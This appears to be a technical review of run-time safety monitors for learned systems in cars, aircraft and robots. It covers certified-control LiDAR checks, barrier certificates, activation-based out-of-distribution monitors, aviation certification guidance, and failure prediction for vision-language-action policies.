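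Take a car that approaches a stationary lorry at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a fallback that brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 40 m to stop, so at 41 m it is still in the recovery region. But the monitor can't wait that long. Suppose that sensing, checking and switching take 0.5 seconds, and that the driving policy could accelerate at 3 m/s² until the fallback takes over. The car would then be moving at 21.5 m/s, and the distance it needs is

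20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² + 21.5² / (2 × 5) ≈ 56.6 m

If the monitor waited until the gap was 40 m, the car would hit the lorry at about 46 km/h.

ASTM separates the trigger threshold, here 56.6 m, from the bounds the system must never cross, here a collision. If the aircraft crosses a bound, the whole run-time assurance system has failed, even if the neural network caused the problem. The designer must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. A larger margin between the threshold and the bound makes a late takeover less likely but causes more false alarms, so the designer should also set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent control from switching back and forth.

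Run-time assurance covers only conditions in which both the monitor and the recovery function work. If a car's monitor can detect obstacles in fog by radar but its recovery function needs visible lane markings, run-time assurance does not cover fog. The designer must restrict the system to the covered conditions, much as a carmaker restricts its system to an operational design domain.

If the lorry is moving, the car can follow more closely, because the lorry also needs some distance to stop. Suppose the lorry is also travelling at 20 m/s and can't brake harder than 8 m/s². It covers at least 25 m before it stops, so the car needs a gap of 56.6 − 25 = 31.6 m. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a framework by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, contains distance rules of this kind. It gives each road user responsibilities, chosen so that no accident happens if everyone meets theirs.

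A few lines of code can check this rule if they receive the correct distances and speeds. Jackson and colleagues point out that RSS gets these from the car's full perception system, which is too complex to verify.

### Three properties that are hard to combine

Jackson and colleagues, a team from MIT, the Toyota Research Institute and a Brazilian university, want a monitor to have three properties:

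- **Verifiable:** it is small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- **Tolerant:** it intervenes only when the proposed action is dangerous.
- **Sensitive:** it keeps the car safe in a wide range of typical conditions, and doesn't merely make collisions less severe.

A monitor can easily have two of the three properties. One that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. RSS can be tolerant and sensitive, but probably not verifiable. Automatic emergency braking generally isn't sensitive, because it may brake too late to prevent the collision.

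A monitor simple enough to verify easily can fail in snow. LiDAR, a laser scanner, measures the distance to whatever reflects its pulses, including snowflakes. A simple monitor might brake when 10% of the points ahead are too close, but it would miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view. With a much lower threshold, it would brake for snow. Software that can distinguish snowflakes from motorcycles would solve this, but it would make the monitor much harder to verify.

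### Making the controller prove its case

In Certified Control, the main controller has to send the monitor a certificate, a package of evidence that the proposed action is safe. The monitor only checks this evidence and doesn't interpret the scene itself. Checking the evidence is easier than interpreting the scene, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one. The controller can use any method to find the evidence, including a neural network.

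The paper's main example is a certificate that the lane ahead is clear. A laser pulse that returns from a wall 30 m away has crossed 30 m of air without hitting anything. The controller removes the points it classifies as snowflakes and sends the rest to the monitor in horizontal rows. In the full design, the scanner signs each point cryptographically, so the controller can select points but can't forge them.

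The monitor checks that every point is at least the stopping distance away, that the points span the lane from side to side and from top to bottom, and that the gaps between them are small enough. If neighbouring points are at most 10 cm apart, an obstacle within the stopping distance that is wider than this and tall enough would have blocked at least one pulse, which then couldn't have returned from beyond that distance.

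If the controller misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and removes its points, it leaves a hole in the pattern. The monitor then rejects the certificate, and the car is not allowed to continue. An error in the snow filter can therefore stop the car unnecessarily, but it can't hide an obstacle of the specified size.

### The trial and the proof

The team tested the check on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted certificates despite the confetti, as long as the car had enough space ahead. When the researchers made the controller wrongly filter out the cables, the monitor rejected the certificate. The paper does not report the number of runs or the false-alarm rate, so the trial shows only that the check can work.

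The monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller's part has 2,162. Only 98 of those 2,162 lines generate the certificate, and the rest belong to two general-purpose libraries. Counting the libraries is reasonable, because a conventional monitor that used them to filter snow would need them verified too. But the 32 lines don't include the Python interpreter or the operating system the monitor runs on. The team expects a real product to use a language better suited to verification.

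The researchers proved by hand that the code matches its specification. They also had to show that the specification rules out obstacles in the real lane. For this, they used Z3, an automated theorem prover, to check a lemma about points along a line, for 3 to 99 points. They then extended the result from a line to a two-dimensional surface by hand, in an argument that appears to contain a small error.

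The paper understates how tall an obstacle must be for the check to be sure to detect it. For obstacles that are wide enough, it gives this height as the maximum distance between rows plus the maximum deviation of a point from its row. But the deviation must be counted twice, because points in the upper row can deviate upwards while those in the lower row deviate downwards. If the rows are 10 cm apart and points may deviate by 2 cm, the gap can be 14 cm tall, while the paper's formula gives 12 cm. The claim is easy to correct without changing the code, but an assessor would want a machine-checked proof of the whole argument.

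The prototype also differed from the design in several ways:

- The scanner didn't sign its points. In timing tests, signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with a shared secret, but about half a second with RSA, a common public-key method.
- The car ran an earlier version of the monitor than the one the team verified, though the researchers call the two functionally indistinguishable.
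- The monitor always assumed top speed, because the car couldn't measure its speed accurately enough.

Even a perfect implementation would prove only a narrow claim. A tall pole thinner than the permitted gap could go undetected, and the monitor can't tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size. It also checks each certificate separately, so a child running towards the lane doesn't count as an obstacle until she is in it. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS rules to certificates, for example to handle crossing traffic.

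Their most basic assumption is that designers can justify the controller's decisions with a logical argument, which they contrast with end-to-end learning. A developer could still run a separate certificate generator beside an end-to-end network, since the monitor runs the same check whatever software selected the points. But the network might often propose safe actions that the generator could not find acceptable evidence for.

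### Barrier certificates

For a braking car, the recovery region takes one line of algebra. For a satellite or a robot it can be very hard to find. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, find it with a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions for such a function:

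1. B is at least 0 in every starting state.
2. B is below 0 in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B is at least 0, dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The third condition allows B to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches 0, so B never becomes negative, as it is in the unsafe states. For the braking car, B can be the distance to the lorry minus the stopping distance. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 41 m from the lorry, its stopping distance is 40 m and B is 1 m. While the car brakes fully, both distances shrink at the same rate, so B stays at 1 m and the car stops 1 m short of the lorry.

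When nobody can write down B, developers can train a neural network to compute it. Someone must then verify that the network meets the conditions in every possible state, which quickly becomes impractical as the network grows. In a satellite example used by Henzinger and colleagues, verifying a network with two layers of 8 neurons took 50 seconds, while verification of one with eight layers of 16 had not finished after two hours.

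Their solution is to verify the certificate during operation, and only for states the system could reach soon. At each step, the monitor calculates a region that contains every state reachable within a set time, given the limits on the controls. If this region includes an unsafe state, the monitor looks for the boundary where B is 0 and checks the conditions on the parts the system could reach. If the check fails, a fallback can take over.

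The researchers simulated one satellite approaching another from 323 random starting states. For a sixteen-layer network with a known flaw, the monitor reported violations in 5 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. The checks averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step, and the satellite's controls changed every 100 milliseconds. This is promising, but the guarantee holds only if every check finishes in time, and the researchers note that checks can take longer near the boundary.

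### Betting against the certificate

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deals with systems affected by chance. In its version, B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and doesn't rise on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of B. If B starts at 0.02, the system has at least a 98% chance of staying safe.

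A learned B may stop meeting these conditions when the robot's surroundings change. The monitor tests for this by placing imaginary bets that B will rise. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it at each step by

1 + λ × (change in B)

The monitor sets λ, the size of the bet, before it observes the change. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A monitor allowed a 5% false-alarm rate therefore raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20. With the largest permitted bets, this happens when B reaches 20 times its starting value, for example by rising from 0.02 to 0.40. The researchers' strategy stops betting when B has recently been falling, which preserves the stake for later rises.

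They also tested the monitor on a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They introduced faults, such as rotating the policy's commands by 180 degrees or pushing the robot's hand with a constant force. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted area in 83 of 180 runs. With the monitor able to stop the arm by raising an alarm, it left in 19, a miss rate of roughly 23% (19 of 83). In some of the misses, the arm left within 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence to raise an alarm.

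These results come from a setting with a lower alarm threshold early in the run. By the paper's formula, the lower threshold raises the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the ordinary threshold, which keeps the 10% limit, the arm left its area in 40 runs, a miss rate of about 48%.

The guarantees of the three methods differ:

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR check of Jackson and colleagues | If the monitor accepts the certificate, there is no obstacle above a set width and height in the lane within the stopping distance | The scanner measures and signs its points correctly, and the stopping distance is right |
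| On-the-fly verification of Henzinger and colleagues | If the monitor gives no warning, the barrier conditions hold along the system's path for a set time ahead | The calculated region contains every reachable state, the verifier is exact, and each check finishes before the next observation |
| Betting test of Cao and colleagues | If the barrier certificate is valid, the chance of a false alarm in one run is at most the chosen level | The monitor observes the true state, sets each bet in advance, and uses the ordinary threshold or one that is stricter early in the run |

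The betting test guarantees nothing about missed failures, which matter more to an assessor. The LiDAR check and the on-the-fly verification support a claim that the system is safe for the moment, but only if the fallback also works.

### Why assessors can accept an external monitor

An external monitor is specified in physical units, so an assessor can recalculate the 56.6 m in the braking example and test it on a track, as they can with the speed and separation limits of a factory robot.

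A separate team can develop the monitor without using the policy's training data, so a gap in those data need not weaken the monitor. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *TIGARS*, recommend considering safety monitors for autonomous vehicles because they reduce how much the learned components must be trusted. But they warn against assuming that the monitor and the learned components fail independently, and want developers to base estimates of the correlation between their failures on experiments where possible. Heavy spray, for example, could impair the policy's camera and the monitor's laser scanner at the same time.

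The monitor's code can also be short enough to verify. This matters because, as Nagarajan and colleagues explain, the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise need. If an error by a driving policy could kill someone, the developer must build these parts to the standard required for potentially fatal errors.

In return, the developer can update the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. However, ASTM warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. Such a function would trigger the fallback often, and each takeover is another chance for the fallback to fail.

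### The monitor has to see too

All of this depends on the monitor having reliable data. F3269 requires the monitor and the recovery function to use only assured data. A system that prevents an aircraft from hitting the ground can work with just the aircraft's position, velocity and a terrain map. A car's monitor also needs the locations of pedestrians, which are not on any map.

Cars usually get this information from neural networks. If the monitor relies on the same pedestrian detector as the policy, the two share its errors, as Cruise's driving software and fallback shared a tracking error. If it relies on a second network, the developer has to certify that network, which is the problem the monitor was meant to avoid. Jackson and colleagues initially wanted to give the monitor its own simplified perception system, but concluded that this would not work.

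The LiDAR check only tests whether something solid is in the way, but it does that well. It relies on the scanner, not on a neural network. Still, it might not have stopped the Cruise car in San Francisco from moving again, because the lane ahead could have been clear while the pedestrian lay under the car.

Other questions are harder to answer without a network. LiDAR measures shapes, so it doesn't help much in finding painted lane lines. For lane detection, the team designed a certificate that contains a camera image and the controller's estimate of where the lane lines are. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, are the right distance apart, and match bright or sharp edges in the image. In tests on recorded drives, it caught several errors by lane-detection software.

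This is weaker evidence than the LiDAR check provides. The team hasn't formally verified the program, and the untrusted controller chooses the brightness thresholds that the monitor uses. Two parallel strips of road repair might also pass the check. It is hard to see how anyone could write even a partial check like this for a police officer's hand signals, which are as hard to specify as pedestrians.

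## Monitors that read a perception network's activations

A simple checker often depends on a neural network for the positions of obstacles. An internal monitor compares the network's activations with those that the training images produced, so it doesn't need a second view of the scene. Researchers have tried this mostly on perception networks, which turn images into labels or positions, while other software does the driving or flying.

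*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on aircraft landing. A network draws a rectangle around the runway in each image from a forward-facing camera. Other software can then calculate the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image. The team, from French research institutes and the aerospace company Thales, added three monitors to the network, each designed to detect a different kind of problem.

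### Three things a monitor can look for

An input can be outside the operational design domain (ODD), for instance if the aircraft is 5 degrees to the side of the approach path and the limit is 4. An input inside the ODD can still be out-of-distribution, such as an image of a runway in a red desert when every runway in training was surrounded by green fields.

Finally, the output can be wrong. The network might draw its rectangle around a taxiway even in an image that closely resembles its training images. The danger to the aircraft comes from wrong outputs, and the other two matter mainly because they make such outputs more likely.

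Many researchers have tested monitors on how well they recognise out-of-distribution inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how many errors a perfect detector of such inputs would catch. They simulated this detector using their knowledge of which images came from the usual test set and which they had added. Their 54 test scenarios covered two networks and three image collections, with added images that showed unknown objects, were blurred or brightened, or had been altered to fool the network. Even for unknown objects, the easiest case, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios.

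An example shows why, and suggests that the problem is worse in operation. One of the networks classified 93.7% of its ordinary images correctly, so it would make 630 errors on 10,000 of them. If the tester adds 10,000 images of unknown objects, the network gets all of them wrong, because it has no correct label to give. The perfect detector catches those 10,000 errors and misses the other 630, or 6% of all errors. But if there are only 100 unknown objects among the 10,000 ordinary images, it catches 100 errors and still misses 630, or 86%.

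The detector can also reject correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the images by a factor of two, the network's accuracy fell to 80%. A perfect detector would reject four correct answers for every wrong one if those images count as out-of-distribution, and would accept all the wrong answers if they don't. Accuracy fell to 55% at a factor of three and 38% at a factor of four, and there is no way to tell from the data where the training distribution ends.

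Guérin and colleagues want researchers to judge monitors by the network errors they catch. This seems right for certification, where a claim about unfamiliar images is useful only if someone can connect it to a hazard. Judging monitors this way also ties the evidence to one version of the network.

### On/off patterns

Early monitors that read a perception network's activations used a few simple methods. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) stored one bit per neuron, which recorded whether the neuron was on or off. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive, so it is off when its output is zero and on otherwise.

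After training, the developer runs the training images through the network again. For each class, such as "stop sign", the monitor stores the on/off patterns that correctly classified images produce in a layer near the output. In operation, it checks whether a new image's pattern is among those stored for the class the network chose. The developer can also let it accept patterns within a small Hamming distance (the number of neurons that differ) of a stored one.

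Suppose the monitor watches four neurons and has stored the patterns 1100 and 1101 for stop signs. A new image produces the activations 0.8, 0, 0.3 and 1.2, so its pattern is 1011. This differs from 1101 in two places and from 1100 in three. A monitor that allows a distance of 1 raises an alarm, while one that allows 2 accepts the image.

The choice of distance matters a lot. The counts below follow from the published percentages for a network that classifies handwritten digits and misclassifies 119 of 10,000 images.

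| Allowed distance | Alarms | Alarms where the network was wrong | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 (31%) |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 (63%) |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 (84%) |

Cheng and colleagues stress that the alarms become more trustworthy as the allowed distance grows, since the share with a real error rises from 11% to 32%. However, the monitor then misses 84% of errors. They also tested a monitor for stop signs and report that at a distance of 3 the network was wrong in 54.54% of the alarms. Their percentages fit a sample of only 240 images, which would make this figure 6 alarms out of 11.

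They argue that their monitor is relatively easy to certify because it never reports a pattern as new by mistake. If it raises an alarm, no correctly classified training image of that class produced that pattern or one within the allowed distance. A statistical detector can't offer this guarantee. But the guarantee covers only alarms, and an assessor would worry more about the 100 errors that raised no alarm.

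*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) extends the original method by using several bits per neuron to record the range in which its value falls, and adds versions that tolerate small disturbances. The original method stored its patterns in a compact data structure that becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons. According to the overview *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a team from universities and industry has since dropped that structure and built on/off monitors that were among the best detectors of out-of-distribution inputs.

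### Boxes around familiar values

An on/off pattern treats an activation of 0.01 the same as one of 50. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, instead record the lowest and highest value that each neuron reaches in training. In their worked example, the monitor watches two neurons, and the training images of one class produce these pairs of values:

(0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39)

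The first neuron ranges from 0 to 0.04 and the second from 0.27 to 0.39. These ranges form a rectangle, or a higher-dimensional box if the monitor watches more neurons. If the network assigns a new image to this class and the neurons' values are (0.03, 0.35), the monitor accepts the answer. At (0.30, 0.35), it raises an alarm because the first value is far above 0.04.

The check takes only two comparisons per neuron, so it adds almost no computing time. But the box also contains combinations of values that never occurred in training. It would accept (0.04, 0.39), though no training image had both values at their maximum. The method reduces this problem by sorting the training images of a class into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each cluster.

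A single unusual training image can greatly enlarge a box. Developers can leave out the training images that the network misclassified, which are often outliers. When Guérin and colleagues did this, the boxes caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%. Boxes caught the most errors of the six monitors they compared, which a test on out-of-distribution inputs alone would not have shown.

Researchers have looked for better shapes than boxes. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considered more complex shapes but stayed with boxes, partly because they take little memory to store and little computation to check. Other researchers have adapted boxes to networks that locate objects in an image, and Dario and colleagues used that version for the runway.

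### Distance in feature space

The third method measures how far an image's activations, here called features, lie from the average for their class. Plain distance would be misleading, because some features vary widely and others hardly at all, and some rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of features for the new image, and μ is the average list for the nearest class. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Lee and colleagues calculate one average per class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, and repeat this for several layers.

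Take two features that both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so that they nearly always rise together. For the values a and b, the formula becomes

D² = (a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19

An image with the values (1, 1) gets 0.2 / 0.19, or about 1. An image with (1, −1) gets 3.8 / 0.19 = 20, because one feature has risen while the other has fallen. A box from −2 to 2 on each feature would accept both.

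The developer has to choose the distance at which the monitor raises an alarm. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that the method also assumes the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional version of a bell curve. If stop signs by day and by night form two separate clumps, the average lies in the empty space between them, and the monitor would treat an image whose features fall there as the most normal. Newer methods avoid this assumption by measuring the distance to the nearest training examples instead.

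### The landing experiment

Dario and colleagues used LARD, a public collection of runway images made with Google Earth Studio. Although LARD was made for this kind of task, only 64% of its 12,212 training images showed the runway from a position and angle inside the system's ODD. The team removed the rest, then trained a small, fast detection network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used images of five others to check the network's progress. The test set contained 2,212 images of 79 further runways.

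The domain check and the second monitor both work without the network's activations. The domain check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted ranges, much as a lane-keeping system checks the car's speed. It doesn't check for clear daylight or fog, which are also part of the ODD, because the images came without that information. The second monitor measures four properties of each image, such as brightness and the number of edges, and rejects images with values that were extreme in the training data.

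The internal monitor draws boxes around values from the layer just before the output. A monitor that reads layers further from the output might do better or worse. Dario and colleagues classify the internal monitor as a detector of wrong outputs, not of unfamiliar inputs. An odd activation can result from an unusual image or from the network's error on an ordinary one, and the monitor can't distinguish between these causes.

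To score the monitors, the team used three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In the simple form used here, they are all shares of the total number of images:

- The safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
- The residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
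- The availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects.

For the internal monitor, the results per 1,000 images were:

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 40 | 162 |
| Network right | 66 | 732 |

The safety gain is therefore 0.040, the residual hazard 0.162 and the availability cost 0.066. The monitor missed 162 of 202 errors (80%).

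The team counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway, drew an extra rectangle or placed its rectangle too inaccurately. This strict rule treats a slightly misplaced rectangle three nautical miles out the same as a missed runway 150 m from the threshold. The original measures can weight errors by their consequences, but someone has to justify the weights. The published figures don't quite agree. The paper reports that the network found 78.1% of the runways, so with one runway per image, at least 21.9% of the images should be wrong, but the reported share is 20.2%.

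The next table compares all three monitors. Its last column, calculated from the other columns, shows the safety gain of a monitor that rejects the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain of random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain check | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
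| Internal boxes | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Only the internal monitor clearly beats chance, catching almost twice as many errors as random alarms would. A weak result is less of a fault in the domain check, since the aircraft should reject images from outside the ODD whether or not the network gets them right. But on these ordinary images, the image properties are almost useless for predicting whether the network is wrong.

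Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other because their gains nearly add up when they are combined. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three monitors that rejected images independently and at random would also catch mostly different errors. Together, the three real monitors caught about half of the errors and rejected 39% of the images that the network got right.

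One rejected image need not end an approach, since the camera soon takes another. But consecutive images look alike, so errors and false alarms probably affect several images in a row. The team tested each image separately, and it concludes that the monitors still reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

### Noise, fog and blur

In a second experiment, the team degraded the test images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or random noise, each at three strengths. The check of image properties looks much better here, though not in every condition. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the check caught every error by rejecting every image, which is sensible if the camera is broken. But it also rejected 95% of the images in the thickest fog, although the network was still right on 71%. In medium frosted-glass blur, it caught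 only 16% of the errors.

The internal monitor did badly. Under the strongest noise, it rejected 6% of the images the network got wrong and 46% of the images the network got right, so pilots would have been better off ignoring it. It may have failed because it checks the values belonging to each rectangle the network draws. If the noise hides the runway completely, the network may draw no rectangle, leaving the monitor nothing to check. An external rule could cover this case by treating a missing runway on final approach as a failure.

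Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out strange images first and using the internal monitor on the rest. The results support that order for noise and brightness, but the filter would miss disturbances such as frosted glass that change the measured properties too little.

### Two driving experiments

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that uses the weather, road type, time of day and camera image quality instead of the perception network's activations. From 6,127 driving images, the monitor learned ten groups of conditions and whether an object detection network is reliable in each. The network was unreliable in two of them, one of which was city streets on clear nights with a dark, low-contrast image. The team chose this approach because people can read its rules, and because they consider activation monitors poorly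 suited to networks that developers keep retraining.

The rules are useful for writing an ODD, and the team turned them into a readable specification. They added little safety as a runtime monitor. The network missed objects in roughly 40% of the validation images. The rule-based monitor's safety gain was 0.0175, compared with 0.2018 for a monitor that raised alarms at random. The comparison is a little unfair because the random monitor rejected 44% of the images and the rule-based one only 3%. At equal alarm rates, the rules would do slightly better than chance.

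For hazardous misses, where the network overlooks a car directly ahead, the safety gain was zero. Salvi and colleagues nevertheless claim in the abstract that their monitor increases safety more than other monitors do. They attribute the low gain to having already excluded the unreliable conditions, which left few hazards to catch. That is plausible, since the figures suggest there were only about 11 hazardous images, but so few images can't show that the monitor works. The figures are also inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard should always add up to the network's own error rate, but for ordinary misses the sum varies from 0.40 to 0.47 between monitors.

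Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, used the internal features of a network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They trained a second output to reconstruct the camera image from those features, using only computer-generated scenes at dawn. The reconstruction should get worse when the scene is unfamiliar.

The scores for dawn overlapped with those for night, rain, snow and other conditions on single images, but separated perfectly when averaged over 50 images. Collecting 50 images takes ten seconds at the dataset's rate of five images a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 139 m in that time. This may be fast enough to detect nightfall, but it is too slow for sudden fog.

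The score was not a reliable measure of the network's accuracy. The network was much less accurate outside its training conditions, but among those unfamiliar scenes, accuracy fell slightly as the reconstruction improved. So although the monitor detected unfamiliar conditions perfectly, it could not distinguish harmless unfamiliar scenes from dangerous ones.

### What aviation authorities ask for

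The landing system would need approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) before airliners in Europe could use it. EASA has published a concept paper with guidance for machine learning, now in its second issue (2024), which defines an ODD for the learned component itself. Dario and colleagues cite the paper to support monitoring for out-of-distribution inputs and collecting training data that represent the ODD.

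The guidance covers software that assists a person (level 1) and software that works together with people (level 2). An aircraft that landed itself with no pilot involved would go beyond both levels. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's consultation on machine-learning systems, *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, draws on the first issue of the guidance.

EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this generic framework to the rules for particular parts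 of aviation, as Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports.

Industry has been working on a matching standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. WG-114, a group at the standards body EUROCAE, is responsible for the European half of the work. The group was still new when Delseny and colleagues wrote about certification in 2021. Such a standard helps an applicant only once the authority accepts it as a way of meeting the rules.

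EASA has examined runtime monitoring in more detail with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft. Their joint report, *CoDANN II*, analyzes a system that spots other air traffic and treats monitoring and out-of-distribution detection together. Such a study lets the authority and a developer work out what evidence might be acceptable, but it is not an approval.

The public accounts of the road-vehicle approvals described in earlier sections do not mention an internal monitor.

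## Monitors that read a robot policy's internal features

Researchers who monitor vision-language-action models (VLAs) try to predict from the policy's activations whether the whole task will fail. A robot arm makes hundreds of small movements to put a lid on a pot, and few of them are right or wrong on their own. This makes its errors harder to count than those of a runway detector, which is right or wrong about each image.

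*SAFE* (2025), by Gu, Ju and colleagues, gives the reason for building such monitors. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) succeed in 80 to 90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but in only 30 to 60% of attempts at new ones. A detector for out-of-distribution inputs would not help much, because developers build VLAs to take on new tasks and the detector might flag all of them.

### Learning from failed attempts

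SAFE is a small network that reads the features in the VLA's last layer, just before the VLA turns them into a movement. At each step it computes a number between 0 and 1 from the features e, and the failure score is the running total:

s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Here g is the small network and σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers label each training run only as a success or a failure, and training raises the scores of failed runs and lowers those of successful ones. Training takes less than a minute, and the detector adds less than a millisecond per step. A second version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a network with a memory of earlier steps.

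Most of the tests were in simulation. Three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST) each attempted all ten tasks in LIBERO-10, a standard benchmark, 50 times per task. The researchers trained the detector on seven tasks and kept the other three unseen. In a second simulator, SimplerEnv, a reproduction of π0 controlled two kinds of robot, each with three seen tasks and one unseen. π0-FAST also controlled a real arm in 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of these tasks and kept three unseen.

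The LIBERO benchmark stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs last longest and a detector could identify every failure from run length alone. Gu and colleagues therefore compared all runs of a task after the same elapsed time.

They also tested other kinds of detector. Some measure how uncertain the policy is about its output, or how much its planned movements differ from one another. Others measure how far the current features are from those in earlier successful and failed runs. The table gives each detector's area under the curve for telling failed runs from successful ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

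| Policy and test | SAFE, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | Best other detector, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.695 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.853 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.752 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.747 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.868 | 0.642 | 0.603 |

SAFE performs best on unseen tasks in three of the five tests. In the other two, the best detector needs ten sampled plans at every step, which makes π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

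The real-arm results matter most for certification, and SAFE's score there falls from 0.868 on seen tasks to 0.642 on new ones. Given one failed and one successful run of new tasks, it would pick out the failed one 64% of the time. Part of the fall may come from the method, because the team chose the detector's settings using the test runs of the seen tasks, which slightly inflated the score on those tasks. The real-arm test is still the fairest one, because every task had as many failures as successes, so a detector couldn't gain by recognising which tasks are hard. Gu and colleagues suspect that failures in the 13 real tasks had little in common.

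### A threshold from nineteen successful runs

A score becomes an alarm only when someone sets a threshold. Conformal prediction is a method of setting one with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, describe a simple version. The developer takes n successful runs that played no part in training, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these peaks. For a false-alarm limit α, the threshold is the k-th smallest peak, where

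k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Suppose that 19 successful runs had these peaks (the numbers are invented):

0.08, 0.11, 0.13, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.27, 0.30, 0.33, 0.35, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.52, 0.58, 0.66, 0.81

For a limit of 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is 0.66. If the next successful run resembles the others, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order once it is added to the list. It exceeds 0.66 only if it takes one of the top two places, and the chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%.

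A stricter limit needs more runs. With a 1% limit, k would be 20, but there are only 19 peaks, so the method sets the threshold at infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm. The developer would need at least 99 successful runs for that limit.

The 10% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs the developer might have collected. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low, and with 19 runs there is about an 8% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 20%.

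The argument depends on the new run being equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Statisticians call such runs exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new runs would not change their probabilities. Exchangeability is plausible if the robot keeps doing the same tasks in the same room. If it moves from stacking blocks to folding cloths, even its successful runs may score higher. If half of them peaked above 0.66, the false-alarm rate would be 50%.

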